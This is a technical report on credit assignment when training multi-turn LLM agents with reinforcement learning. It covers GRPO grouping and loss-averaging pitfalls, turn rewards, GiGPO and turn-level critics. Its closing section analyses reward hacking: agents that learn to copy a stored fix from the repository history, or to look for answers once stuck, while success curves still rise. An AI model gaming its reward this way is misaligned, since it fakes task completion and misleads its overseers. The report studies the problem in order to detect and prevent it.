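Some environments also give rewards during the episode. A single-turn trainer treats every response as the end of the episode, so each sample's return includes the reward from its own turn but no later rewards.

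AgileRL's *Multi-turn finetuning with LLMPPO, LLMREINFORCE, and GRPO*, a tutorial for another training library, gives the general formula for the advantage of a turn:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} (\gamma \lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for turn $t$, $V$ is a critic's estimate of the reward still to come, and $\lambda$ controls how much the sum relies on the critic. Setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero reduces the sum to $A_t = r_t - V(s_t)$, which leaves out everything that happens after the turn. A trainer computes this same quantity if it scores each turn only on its immediate reward.

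Suppose the repair agent can submit an edit at once, which works 10% of the time, or read the log first, which earns nothing but raises the success rate of the next turn's edit to 50%. If each turn is trained only on its immediate reward, guessing an edit averages 0.1 and reading the log averages 0, so the agent learns to guess. A team would probably notice that, because the success rate falls towards 10%. The problem is harder to notice if the environment also gives a small reward for each well-formed tool call. The reward then rises as the agent makes fewer formatting errors, even though the agent isn't learning to use its early turns to find bugs.

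Per-step grouping has this property even in the setting where rLLM recommends it, if each step's reward is only the correctness of that step's solution. A first solution that fails but produces an informative error message then earns no credit for the improved second solution.

A milder form of the fault can arise when someone copies a discount factor from one program to another. AgileRL discounts once per turn and suggests $\gamma = 0.99$ for PPO. The PPO code in verl, the library that Yu and colleagues trained with, discounts once per model-written token. In the repair episode, the model writes 240 tokens between the end of turn 1 and the final reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, turn 1 gets 98% of that reward if discounting is per turn and 9% if it is per token.

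### Comparing turns by number

Now suppose that every sample carries its episode's final reward, but the software compares each sample only with samples from the same turn number in the other episodes. Turns 1 and 2 each have four samples, which receive the correct advantages of +1 and −1. From turn 3 onwards, only the two failed episodes are still running. Their rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero, and 12 of the 20 samples contribute nothing. If the agent made its decisive mistake at turn 5, training on this group does nothing to discourage it.

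The contexts also differ, since by turn 2 of the repair task some episodes contain the test log and others the build log. Grouping turns that share the same state avoids this mismatch, which adds noise but no systematic error, as in whole-episode comparisons. Comparing turns by number may even fit better late in an episode, because an agent still working at turn 30 probably has worse prospects than average and is compared with others in a similar position.

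Groups for late turns are small, though. When only one episode reaches turn 9, its group has a single member, and verl's GRPO function sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the advantage is the raw reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, a lone success gets an advantage of 1, and a lone failure gets 0, so it isn't penalized. With rewards on a scale of 0 to 100, the sample could get an advantage of 100 in a batch where most values are near 1 and dominate the update.

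### Averaging over samples instead of episodes

verl's GRPO function groups all rows with the same label. If a data pipeline stores one row per turn and labels each row with its task, the function averages over turns and treats the eight rows of an eight-turn episode as separate samples.

In the example, four of the 20 samples come from successful episodes. The mean reward across all 20 is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, which gives the following advantages.

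| | Mean over 4 episodes | Mean over 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Each turn of a short success | +1 | +2 |
| Each turn of a long failure | −1 | −0.5 |
| Sum over one short success | +2 | +4 |
| Sum over one long failure | −8 | −4 |

Averaging over samples halves the penalty on the long failures and doubles the credit for the short successes. The sums in the last column balance, but the policy gradient doesn't require this. Any baseline independent of the episode, whether 0.5 or 0.2, gives the same average update. In a very large group, the sample mean is nearly independent of any one episode, so the fault mostly changes the noise and, through the standard deviation, the size of the step. It might even reduce the noise, because the length-weighted mean is the baseline that gives the update the lowest variance if every turn contributes an equal and independent amount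 of noise.

In small groups, the sample mean causes a systematic error because an episode influences its own baseline in proportion to its length. If one of the two failing agents had given up after two turns, the group would have had 14 samples with a mean of 0.29, and each of that agent's turns would have received −0.63. Because it continued for six more useless turns, each turn received only −0.50. Training therefore favours prolonging attempts that are going to fail. It also favours shorter successes, since a success that took eight turns instead of two would have received +1.26 per turn instead of +2. In a group of 64 episodes with the same mix, giving up early changes the penalty per turn only from −0.500 to −0.506.

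Splitting episodes also distorts leave-one-out baselines. Computed over whole episodes, they give advantages of ±0.67 for these rewards, but verl's version, applied to the 20 rows, gives +0.84 and −0.21. For a turn in a failed episode, seven of the 19 other rows used to compute the baseline come from that same episode, so the baseline is no longer independent of it.

The fault disappears when all episodes have the same number of turns, so a test on a fixed-length task would not detect it. The four code-repair episodes had three turns each, and the mean over their 12 samples is 0.5, the same as the mean over episodes.

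Averaging over samples can also distort the reward curve. If the dashboard reports the mean reward per sample, the example group scores 0.2. If the agent learns to give up after two turns on the tasks it fails, the mean rises to 0.5, although the agent still solves only two of the four tasks.

### How loss averaging weights turns and episodes

Even when the advantages are correct, the way the software combines thousands of token losses into one number determines how much each turn and each episode counts. *Per-sequence* averaging takes the mean over the tokens of each sample and then the mean over samples. *Per-token* averaging sums all token losses in the batch and divides by the number of tokens. A *fixed divisor* replaces the token count with a constant.

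The policy gradient is a sum over tokens, so dividing it by a constant changes only its scale. Per-token averaging gives all tokens in a batch equal weight, but its divisor still varies with response length. According to Hugging Face, per-token averaging reduces the length bias of the original GRPO loss without fully removing it.

Splitting an episode matters most under per-sequence averaging, because each piece then counts as its own sequence. The three turns of the repair episode have 60, 40 and 200 tokens. Storing the episode as one sample gives them 20%, 13% and 67% of its weight. Storing each turn as a separate sample gives each a third, so a token in turn 2 counts five times as much as a token in turn 3.

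Splitting also changes how much weight each episode gets. In the group with 2, 2, 8 and 8 turns, each episode has 25% of the weight when kept whole. After splitting, each long failure supplies eight of the 20 samples and has 40% of the weight, while each short success has 10%. A team that switches from whole episodes to one sample per call therefore changes what it optimises, even if it keeps the same averaging setting.

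Dividing a sample's loss by its length gives each token in a long failure a smaller penalty. After splitting, each turn is its own sample, so the division uses the length of that turn. At an advantage of −1, each token gets 1/40 of the sample's penalty in a 40-token turn and 1/200 in a 200-token turn, so the agent can reduce the per-token penalty for a bad turn by writing more.

The algorithm's name doesn't determine which average a run uses. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* notes that the original GRPO paper averaged per sequence, and warns that this may be unstable when the model writes long chains of reasoning. Both verl and Hugging Face's TRL now average per token by default. In SWIFT, another training library, the "grpo" option averages per sequence, according to its *Loss Types* documentation. verl's loss for GSPO, a variant with one importance ratio per sequence,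 always averages per sequence, whatever mode the caller passes.

Splitting a batch across several processors can also introduce an error. Suppose one processor holds the two short successes, with 200 tokens in total, and another holds the two long failures, with 800. If each processor averages over its own tokens and the software then averages the two results, a token from a success counts four times as much as a token from a failure. The weights therefore depend on how the episodes were distributed among the processors. verl raises an exception if its per-token average is used on several processors without the token count of the whole batch.

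### A check by hand

Because the example group has only 20 samples, a developer can test the real data pipeline by passing them through it and comparing the advantages with values calculated by hand. In the table, "by number" means the software compares turns with the same number.

| Grouping | Success, turn 1 | Success, turn 2 | Failure, turn 1 | Failure, turn 2 | Failure, turns 3–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
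| Correct | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward on last turn only, all samples together | −0.33 | +3 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Immediate reward only, by number | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Final reward on all turns, by number | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Final reward on all turns, all samples together | +2 | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Software that divides by $N-1$ when computing the standard deviation, as verl does, gives ±0.87 in the "Correct" row and +1.95 and −0.49 in the bottom row. When the only reward comes at the end, storing it on the last turn produces the same raw scores as scoring each turn on its immediate reward. The rows for these two methods differ only because the software groups the samples differently.

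Rerunning the test with the reward of one long episode changed from 0 to 1 shows whether the final reward reaches every turn. The group then has three successes out of four, and the advantages of all eight turns in the changed episode should move from −1 to +0.58. If only the last turn's advantage becomes positive, the reward is not reaching the earlier turns.

The advantages can be correct while the loss weights tokens incorrectly, so the loss function needs its own test, with turns of unequal length. Suppose every first turn has 20 tokens and every later turn has 60, for a total of 1,040 tokens across the 20 samples. With the correct advantages of ±1 and all importance ratios equal to 1, the developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's log-probability. Under per-token averaging, every gradient has magnitude 1/1,040. Under per-sequence averaging, the magnitude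 is 1/400 for tokens in first turns and 1/1,200 for all others.

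## Rewards and value estimates for individual turns

Episode-level credit gives the choice of log, the choice of file and the edit the same advantage, even when the software assigns advantages exactly as the team intended. Giving each turn its own advantage requires an estimate of $Q(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t)$, the amount by which one action changed the expected reward. Neither term can be observed directly, so the trainer has to combine the final reward with extra rewards during the episode, other episodes that passed through the same state, or a critic. Any of these can be wrong while the reward curve looks normal.

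### Rewards for turns, added to the outcome

MT-GRPO, a multi-turn version of GRPO, pays the agent for individual turns as well as for the result. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, define the advantage of turn $k$ in episode $i$, which has $K$ turns, as

$$A_{i,k}=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A^{I}_{i,l}+\alpha^{\,K-k}A^{O}_{i}$$

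$A^{I}_{i,l}$ is the reward for turn $l$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. $A^{O}_i$ is the outcome reward, normalized the same way, and $\alpha$ is a discount between 0 and 1. A turn gets credit for its own reward and for later ones, but not for earlier ones.

For a fair comparison at turn $k$, all members of the group must start from the same history. The software therefore samples $G$ continuations at every turn except the last, producing $G^{K-1}$ episodes. With eight continuations and five turns, one task needs 4,096 episodes. All episodes must also have the same number of turns.

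Wei and colleagues tested MT-GRPO on a two-turn task, where it needs no more episodes than GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. It gave exactly the right answer 50.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% for GRPO with all rewards merged into one score. GRPO trained on the outcome alone is a less useful comparison because it stopped using the search tool and ended at zero. The MT-GRPO and merged-reward agents searched about equally well, scoring 0.39 and 0.37 out of 0.5, so the gain came mostly from the answering turn. Judging by the formula, this is probably because MT-GRPO trains the answer on the outcome alone, whereas a merged score also credits the answer for how well the search went.

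MT-PPO, the PPO version, puts each turn's reward on the last token of that turn and gets its baseline from a critic, so it needs no tree of continuations. On seven question-answering datasets, with up to four turns, Wei and colleagues report an average exact match of 0.447, compared with 0.432 for outcome-only PPO and 0.351 for outcome-only GRPO. Part of the small gain over PPO may come from better formatting, since the agent followed the required format 99.9% of the time instead of 89.5%. The gap was larger on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model solved 65.6% of puzzles with MT-PPO, compared with 50.8% for PPO with merged rewards and 38.3% for PPO with outcome rewards only.

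### When the turn reward outweighs the task

Turn rewards can reinforce tool calls even when the agent uses the tool badly. In MT-GRPO, a small turn bonus is not necessarily safe just because the outcome reward is much larger, though teams often assume it is.

Suppose a valid tool call earns 0.1, solving the task earns 1, and episodes have six turns. Of four episodes, two make a valid call in each of the first five turns and fail. The other two make no calls and succeed. The totals are 0.5 and 1, so GRPO with merged rewards gives the failures an advantage of −1 and the successes +1. MT-GRPO normalizes the rewards at each of the first five turns separately, so 0.1 becomes +1 and 0 becomes −1. With $\alpha=1$, the first turn of a failed episode gets the sum of its five turn advantages and its outcome advantage, $5-1=+4$, and the first turn of a successful one gets −4. Cutting the bonus to 0.001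 changes almost nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

A team that plots only the total reward could see it rise while the agent learns to make calls. Wei and colleagues saw a related pattern when they split episodes into single-turn samples and ran PPO on each. The agents earned high turn rewards but gave poor answers. Their average exact match was 0.293 when each sample had its own turn's reward.

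Their reward for MT-PPO is more carefully designed. A judge model that can see the correct answer gives 0.1 for correct format and 0.3 for useful search results, and subtracts 0.1 for every search so far. A well-formatted first search that finds nothing useful scores 0, and a second one scores -0.1. The search penalty needed tuning. Without it, the number of turns became erratic, and tripling it lowered accuracy.

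Another safeguard is to reward the change in some measure of progress instead of the call itself. Opening the faulty file might add 0.2 to the reward and closing it might subtract 0.2, so repeating the pair a hundred times would add nothing.

### The 14-point drop

Verma's account of post-training repeats the figure that turn rewards made an agent 14 percentage points worse. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, after training customer-service agents on the airline part of τ-bench. They compared turns at the same position across groups of four episodes. Their first scheme gave a reward of 1.0 for a tool call that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for any look-up and 0.1 for other calls that changed the database. Here are the pass rates of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters,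 about 3 billion of them active for each token.

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO, outcome only | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, first turn rewards | 54.0% |
| First turn rewards, outcome weighted down | 56.5% |
| Recalibrated turn rewards | 69.5% |

In their abstract, Modecrua and colleagues attribute the gap to a conflict between the signs of the turn reward and the outcome signal. In a failed episode, a look-up gets about +0.05 from its own reward and −0.87 from the outcome, so training discourages it. But outcome-only GRPO also discourages look-ups in failed episodes and encourages them in successful ones, so the sign in failed episodes is not enough to show harm. Later in the paper, they attribute only 5% of the gap to this conflict. They attribute 70% to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the outcome-only run, and 25%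 to turn rewards that drew the gradient towards calls unrelated to success. The published runs don't vary these factors one at a time, so the percentages are estimates at best.

Without turn rewards, every $A^I$ is zero and MT-GRPO's formula becomes GRPO's. The two outcome-only runs in the table should therefore have computed the same advantages, yet they also finished 14 points apart, after 480 and 60 steps. This is a stronger reason for caution, because settings other than the turn rewards can evidently change the score by that much. The test set has 50 tasks with four trials each, so a pass rate near 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points even if the trials are independent.

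A 4-billion-parameter model fell from 63.8% to 57.3% with the same turn rewards, which is consistent with the claim that the rewards do harm but doesn't prove it. The experiments show that an agent trained with reasonable-looking turn rewards can perform worse than an untrained one, but not that the rewards caused a 14-point loss.

The remedy takes little enough work to be worth trying anyway. Modecrua and colleagues counted how often each type of call appeared in successful and failed episodes. Exact matches appeared in 68.4% of successful episodes and 1.3% of failed ones. Look-ups appeared in 50.1% and 50.0% respectively, so they set the look-up reward to zero. They also penalised database changes that matched nothing in the reference solution. The recalibrated run finished 1.5 points above the outcome-only run, a difference well within the noise.

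If every episode contains a particular look-up, that look-up will show no correlation with success, even if no episode could succeed without it. Removing its bonus does no harm as long as the outcome reward still credits the turn, but penalising it would do harm.

Wang and Ammanabrolu found no simple relation between the frequency of rewards and success. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that initially solved 29% of TextWorld tasks. With PPO, it solved 41% when rewarded only at the end, 29% when rewarded about every three steps and 58% when rewarded nearly every step. With RLOO, the same reward schedules gave 35%, 55% and 55%. RLOO gives the whole episode one score, so its gain suggests that extra rewards can help without turn-level credit, by making that score more informative.

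### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Turn rewards require someone to decide what a good turn looks like. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid this with GiGPO, which looks for states that occur more than once among the episodes of a group and compares the actions taken there:

$$A^{S}(a_t)=\frac{R_t-\operatorname{mean}(\text{returns from the same state})}{F},\qquad A(a_t)=A^{E}+\omega A^{S}(a_t)$$

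$R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$ is the discounted reward from turn $t$ onwards, $A^E$ is the usual episode-level advantage, and $\omega$ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments. $F$ is either the standard deviation of the returns or 1. The method needs no critic and no additional episodes.

In the code-repair group, suppose two states count as the same if the agent has just read the same log or file, and take $\gamma=1$ with $F$ as the standard deviation. At turn 3, episodes 1, 2 and 3 have the faulty file open, so the correct edits get +0.71 each and the wrong one gets −1.41. Episode 4 has the unrelated file open, and no other episode shares that state, so its edit gets zero. This happens to be right, because no edit could have succeeded there. At turn 2, episodes 2 and 4 share the build log, and GiGPO correctly scores opening the faulty file above opening the unrelated one. But episodes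 1 and 3 get +1 and −1 for the same action, opening the faulty file after reading the test log.

That contradiction is the same noise that appeared in the edit example. GiGPO gives each action a better-fitting baseline, but it still estimates the action's effect from the final reward alone.

Discounting also distinguishes actions by how many turns before the reward they occur. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a shopping agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another episode, it clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. Suppose the discount is 0.95 per turn and the reward comes four turns after the wrong click and two after the right one. The returns are 0.81, 0.90 and 0, and with $F=1$ the advantages are +0.24, +0.33 and −0.57. The order is right, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage, and it ranks below the right click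 only because of the discount.

The gains over GRPO are large in environments where states recur. The entries are success rates over three seeds, with $F=1$ for GiGPO.

| Task | Model | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| WebShop | 7B | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The comparison itself took about half a second of a 363-second training step.

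### When states don't match

GiGPO depends on a rule for when two states count as the same. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) writes this rule as a function of two states that returns 0 or 1. If tool replies contain a timestamp or a session number, an exact comparison returns 0 for almost every pair. Each turn is then alone in its group, $A^S$ is zero everywhere, and GiGPO becomes GRPO. Feng and colleagues reasonably present this as a guaranteed minimum, but it is also a silent failure, because the run is labelled GiGPO and uses as much compute as GiGPO but learns like GRPO. Reusing verl's rule for single-member groups would be worse, because it would give lone turns their raw return as an advantage.

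Throughout training in ALFWorld, less than 35% of groups had only one member. Late in training, most groups had six to eight members because all eight episodes took much the same route. These large groups provide little information, since most of the actions in them are the same.

Very large groups indicate a different problem. At step 10, 5.6% of the groups had at least 50 members, which is possible with eight episodes only if some of them return to the same state. Suppose eight episodes visit a state, four of them succeed, and one of the failures gets stuck and visits it 20 times. The group then has 27 members, and its mean return is 0.15 instead of the 0.5 it would be if each episode visited once. With $F=1$ and no discount, each turn in the loop is penalized by only 0.15, and the penalty per turn shrinks further as the agent repeats the state more often.

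Feng and colleagues suggest approximate matching as future work. ProxMO, a method by Fang and colleagues, goes in this direction by assigning credit according to proximity. In general, such a baseline can be a weighted average

$$b(s)=\frac{\sum_j w(s,s_j)\,R_j}{\sum_j w(s,s_j)}$$

with higher weights $w$ for more similar states. Few turns then lack a comparison, but the measure of similarity becomes something else that can fail quietly. Two database records that differ in one digit look nearly identical as text and may call for opposite actions. If similarity depends only on what came before the action, and the returns come from other episodes, a bad match makes the baseline noisier without biasing the gradient.

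### A critic for each turn

A critic can estimate the value of a state that no other episode visited. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the formula quoted from AgileRL in the previous section, is the usual way to turn its predictions into advantages. The software can compute it backwards from the last turn:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

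Each $\delta_t$, called a temporal-difference error, measures how much better or worse the prospects look after the turn than before it.

To see what $\lambda$ does, take episode 3 of the repair task, where the agent's only mistake was the edit, and suppose that $\gamma=1$.

| | Turn 1: log | Turn 2: file | Turn 3: edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the turn | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.75 |
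| Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | −0.43 | −0.56 | −0.75 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.75 |

With $\lambda=0$, only the edit is penalized. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction, so the critic is only a baseline and its errors add noise but no bias. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantages in a short episode are much closer to those for $\lambda=1$, and both good choices are still penalized. Wei and colleagues ran MT-PPO with $\gamma=\lambda=1$, so any turn-level credit in their results comes from the turn rewards, not the critic.

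Lower values of $\lambda$ make the critic's mistakes matter more. Suppose the critic predicts 0.40 after the agent reads the build log and 0.75 after it opens any file, including the unrelated one in episode 4. With $\lambda=0$, opening the unrelated file has an advantage of +0.35. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage is −0.40, whatever the critic predicts after the file is opened.

The critic's loss may not show that the critic is useless. A useless critic that predicts the average success rate $p$ in every state has a mean squared error of $p(1-p)$ on 0/1 rewards. As the agent's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the critic appears to be learning. With $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=1$, such a critic gives every turn except the last an advantage of zero.

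Turn-PPO, from Li and colleagues, treats each response as one action and takes the critic's value estimate once per turn, at the last token before the agent responds. They argue that a critic trained at every token has to learn from two very different kinds of transition. Within a response, each transition adds a single token, but at the end of a turn it adds a whole block of tool output. They think the critic learns an average of the two and becomes less accurate.

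Turn-PPO also multiplies the importance ratios of all tokens in a turn and applies PPO's limit to the product. If each of 200 tokens becomes only 0.2% more likely, the product is about 1.49. This exceeds a typical limit of 1.2, so a turn with a positive advantage contributes no gradient. Li and colleagues mention the geometric mean, which would be 1.002 here, as a more stable alternative.

### Discounting and observation tokens

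Applying a per-turn discount to every token, the copying mistake from the previous section, does far more damage in long episodes. A discount of 0.99 per turn leaves 95% of the final reward after five turns, but 0.99 per token leaves 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. Raising the discount closer to one only shifts the problem to longer episodes. At 0.9999 per token, about 0.005% of the reward remains after 100,000 tokens.

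The same goes for $\lambda$. At 0.95 per token, an error 1,000 tokens later has almost no weight, so the training signal for early turns comes only from the critic's predictions about them. Training still works normally on the last turn, which can make the reward rise. PPO code also commonly rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of one, so their spread looks normal.

Discounting per token also changes which behaviour gets the highest discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward halves every 69 tokens, so 69 more tokens of reasoning are worthwhile only if they at least double the chance of success. If the software also counts observation tokens, reading the 900-token log multiplies the later reward by about 0.0001, so an agent gets a higher discounted reward by guessing than by reading the log.

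GAE can go wrong at observation tokens even without a discount. Suppose a turn ends at token $t$ and the tool's reply has $m$ tokens, at which the critic outputs $u_1,\dots,u_m$. Let $V'$ and $A'$ be the value and advantage at the start of the next turn. If the code steps through every token with $\gamma=1$ and no reward in between, the errors add up to

$$A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda^{j-1}u_j\;-\;V_t\;+\;\lambda^{m}\,(V'+\lambda A')$$

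The correct result is $V'-V_t+\lambda A'$. The two results agree when $\lambda=1$, because the values at observation tokens cancel. With $\lambda=0.95$ and a 900-token log, $\lambda^m$ is about $10^{-20}$, and the first 20 tokens of the log carry 64% of the sum's weight. The credit for the agent's decision to read the log then depends on the critic's output over the log's opening lines. If the loss mask also excludes those positions from the critic's training, the critic's outputs there were never fitted to any target.

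The remedy is to skip the reply, so that the first token of each turn directly follows the last token of the previous one. The value before that first token must still come from the critic's output at the final observation token, because the critic has not processed the whole reply until then. Code that sets the critic's output to zero at every observation token would erase the value at the start of each turn.

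### A critic that sees the solution

The training software often has information that it must hide from the agent, such as a reference solution. SWEET-RL, introduced by Yifei Zhou and colleagues in 2025, gives this information to the critic. The agent writes code or designs web pages with a simulated user who answers questions. The critic is itself a language model $\pi_\phi$, and the advantage of a turn with $L$ tokens is

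$$A(h_t,a_t,c)=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_j\mid h_t,y_{<j},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid h_t,y_{<j},c)}$$

where $c$ is the hidden information and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training. The critic learns from pairs of episodes on the same task. Training raises the sum of the advantages in the better episode above the sum in the worse one, and the agent then learns to prefer the turns that the critic ranks highest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method gained about six percentage points over other multi-turn methods on ColBench, a benchmark that came with it.

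Training constrains only the sum of the turn scores in each episode. If successful agents always ask a question before writing the code, the critic fits the data equally well whether it credits the question or the code. Access to the solution may bias how it divides the credit. Suppose the user wants one of two date formats. Guessing works half the time, while asking first leads to success 95% of the time. A critic that has learned to score resemblance to the solution rates a lucky guess highly and a question poorly, because the question looks nothing like the finished code. This critic can still rank whole episodes well enough to look accurate.

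### Combining turn and token values

Turn-level credit treats all the tokens of a response alike, although a tool call may stand or fall with one argument. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two outputs, a value for the turn and a value before each token. The advantage of token $j$ in turn $k$ is

$$A_{k,j}=A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\big)$$

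where the bar denotes the mean over the tokens of the turn and $\alpha$ is a scale between 0.25 and 3, depending on the task. GAE runs separately for turns and tokens, with $\gamma=\lambda=0.95$ per turn and 1 per token, and skips the observation tokens.

Subtracting the mean token advantage within a turn keeps the average over its tokens equal to the turn advantage. Suppose the turn advantage is +0.2, the token advantages are −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, and their weight is $\alpha=3$. Adding the weighted token advantages to the turn advantage gives −1.3, −0.7 and −0.1, which discourages every token of a good turn. Subtracting the mean of −0.3 before weighting gives −0.4, +0.2 and +0.8, which average +0.2. On WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success was 72.8% with the subtraction and 55.0% without it.

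With $\gamma=\lambda=1$, a token's advantage is the remaining reward, which is the same for every token in a turn, minus the critic's value. Subtracting the turn's mean advantage cancels the reward and leaves $\overline{V_k}-V_{k,j}$. The differences between tokens in a turn therefore come entirely from the critic, whether the episode succeeded or failed. If the token values are wrong, the outcome can't correct this part of the update.

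Chen, Yang and colleagues also compared the methods on Sokoban, using a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and on ScienceWorld, a text environment with science tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The entries are success rates in percent. "Token PPO" runs GAE over the agent's tokens across turns.

| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | Token PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, sparse reward | 28.7 | 63.8 | 35.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
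| Sokoban, dense reward | 60.9 | 47.7 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 |

Turn-PPO alone achieves most of the gain over GRPO, and adding token values contributes between 1.5 and 7 points. GiGPO did better than GRPO on Sokoban with sparse rewards but worse with dense ones, so its results on ALFWorld and WebShop don't generalize to every setting. Turn-level values aren't always better than token-level values either, since token PPO slightly outperformed Turn-PPO on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

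These figures come from repeated evaluations of one trained model (a single evaluation for ScienceWorld), so they leave out the variation between training runs, which may be considerable. WebShop success fell from 68.0% to 59.8% when the token loss was added to the critic's training, even though the agent still learned from turn advantages alone. Even the 17.8-point gain from subtracting the mean needs replication with several training seeds.

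The efficiency result is probably more robust. On the text benchmarks, VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the pretrained model's 28 layers. This cut the critic's share of a training step on ALFWorld from 25.6% to 3.8% without reducing success.

### Matching the estimator to the task

MT-GRPO fits tasks with a fixed number of turns, either two or three, and an intermediate result that a program can check, such as one search followed by an answer. If the number of turns varies, the same rewards are easier to use in PPO. Either way, the team should plot turn rewards and outcomes separately.

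GiGPO suits simulators and websites with a limited number of distinct states. It is less suited to code repair, where all agents start from the same repository but rarely reach exactly the same state after their first few edits, so most comparisons would cover only the opening turns.

A turn-level critic is a better choice for long episodes with few repeated states, especially if most turns don't affect the result. SWEET-RL's variant makes sense when a reference solution exists and the agent has to find out what the user wants. Token-level values are worth adding when single tokens within a turn matter, as in long tool calls with exact arguments, but only after the turn-level critic works.

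None of these comparisons involved repairs to real software, and the largest agent with a turn-level critic had 8 billion parameters. For a new software-repair task, a cautious approach is to start with one well-graded score per episode, then add a turn-level critic with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda$ close to 1, where a poor critic mostly adds noise. Lowering $\lambda$ makes sense once the critic's predictions, grouped by turn, match the rewards later earned in those episodes.

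## Rewards that can be earned without doing the task

Even a critic that predicts rewards perfectly can't correct for rewards that the agent can earn without doing the task. If the repair agent's repository contains a copy of the finished fix, the tests pass whether the agent works out the edit or copies it. A perfect critic would then correctly assign a high advantage to the turn in which the agent starts looking for the copy.

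In this report, *reward leakage* means reward that an agent can earn without doing the intended task, because it can access the answer, the test or the score. The term has no settled meaning. *SeekJudge* (2026) uses "leakage" for information from evaluation cases that gets into a reward model, while *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) applies a "leakage penalty" when a model speaks its private reasoning aloud. Papers on coding agents mostly use "reward hacking", which describes what the agent does, whereas leakage is a property of the environment and exists before any agent exploits it. Neither term has to imply that the model knows it is doing something wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not by what the model understood.

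### Why the curves look healthy

Suppose honest attempts to repair a bug succeed 20% of the time, while searching the repository's stored history for the fix succeeds 90% of the time. At first the agent searches in only 1% of episodes. In a large GRPO group, searching then has an average advantage of +1.71, and an honest attempt has one of −0.02. Once the agent searches in 90% of episodes, its overall success rate is 83% and an honest attempt has an average advantage of −1.68, so training strongly discourages debugging.

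This calculation is correct. The policy gradient points towards higher expected reward, and searching raises it more than anything else the agent can do. A dashboard would show success climbing from 21% to 83%, as it might if the agent had become good at debugging.

The turns in which the agent works on the task also lose their training signal. If the agent can look up the fix at turn 20 whatever it did in the first 19 turns, those turns are routine in Pernot and Retault's sense, and their updates cancel on average. *BOW* (2025), a paper on training models to reason before they predict the next word, proves a version of this for single answers: when the answer no longer depends on the reasoning, the gradient for the reasoning vanishes, though the answers can keep improving.

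Longer episodes give an agent more chances to find a shortcut. If an agent has a 0.2% chance of finding the stored fix on each turn, it will find it in 0.6% of three-turn episodes and 9.5% of 50-turn episodes. In a group of eight 50-turn episodes, there is a 55% chance that the agent finds it at least once, and one success gives GRPO something to reinforce. An agent that can run code also has far more places to look than a model that only writes an answer. In long episodes, the agent is also often stuck. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that coding models usually try a task honestly first and look for the answer once they get stuck, mostly on the hardest tasks and even where nothing could leak.

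### When the answer is in the environment

KG-R1 is an agent that answers questions from Freebase, a database of about 950 million facts. For each question, it gets only a small extract, which its developers built to contain the path to the answer. Yu and colleagues audited the published extracts for WebQSP, a set of factual questions. The median extract has 1,638 entities, such as people and places. Correct answers have a median of 11 links to other entities in the extract, compared with 3 for entities in general, because the extraction pulled in the facts surrounding each answer.

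Ranking entities by their number of links, without using the question, put a right answer first for 9.41% of questions, in the top five for 24.11% and in the top ten for 33.27%. Yu and colleagues compare the top-ten figure with 0.19% for random selection. But 0.19% looks like the rate for a single random pick, since ten picks from at most 2,000 entities would include a given answer at least 0.5% of the time. It is probably fairer to compare 9.41% with 0.19%, or 33.27% with about 2%, though the leak is large in either case.

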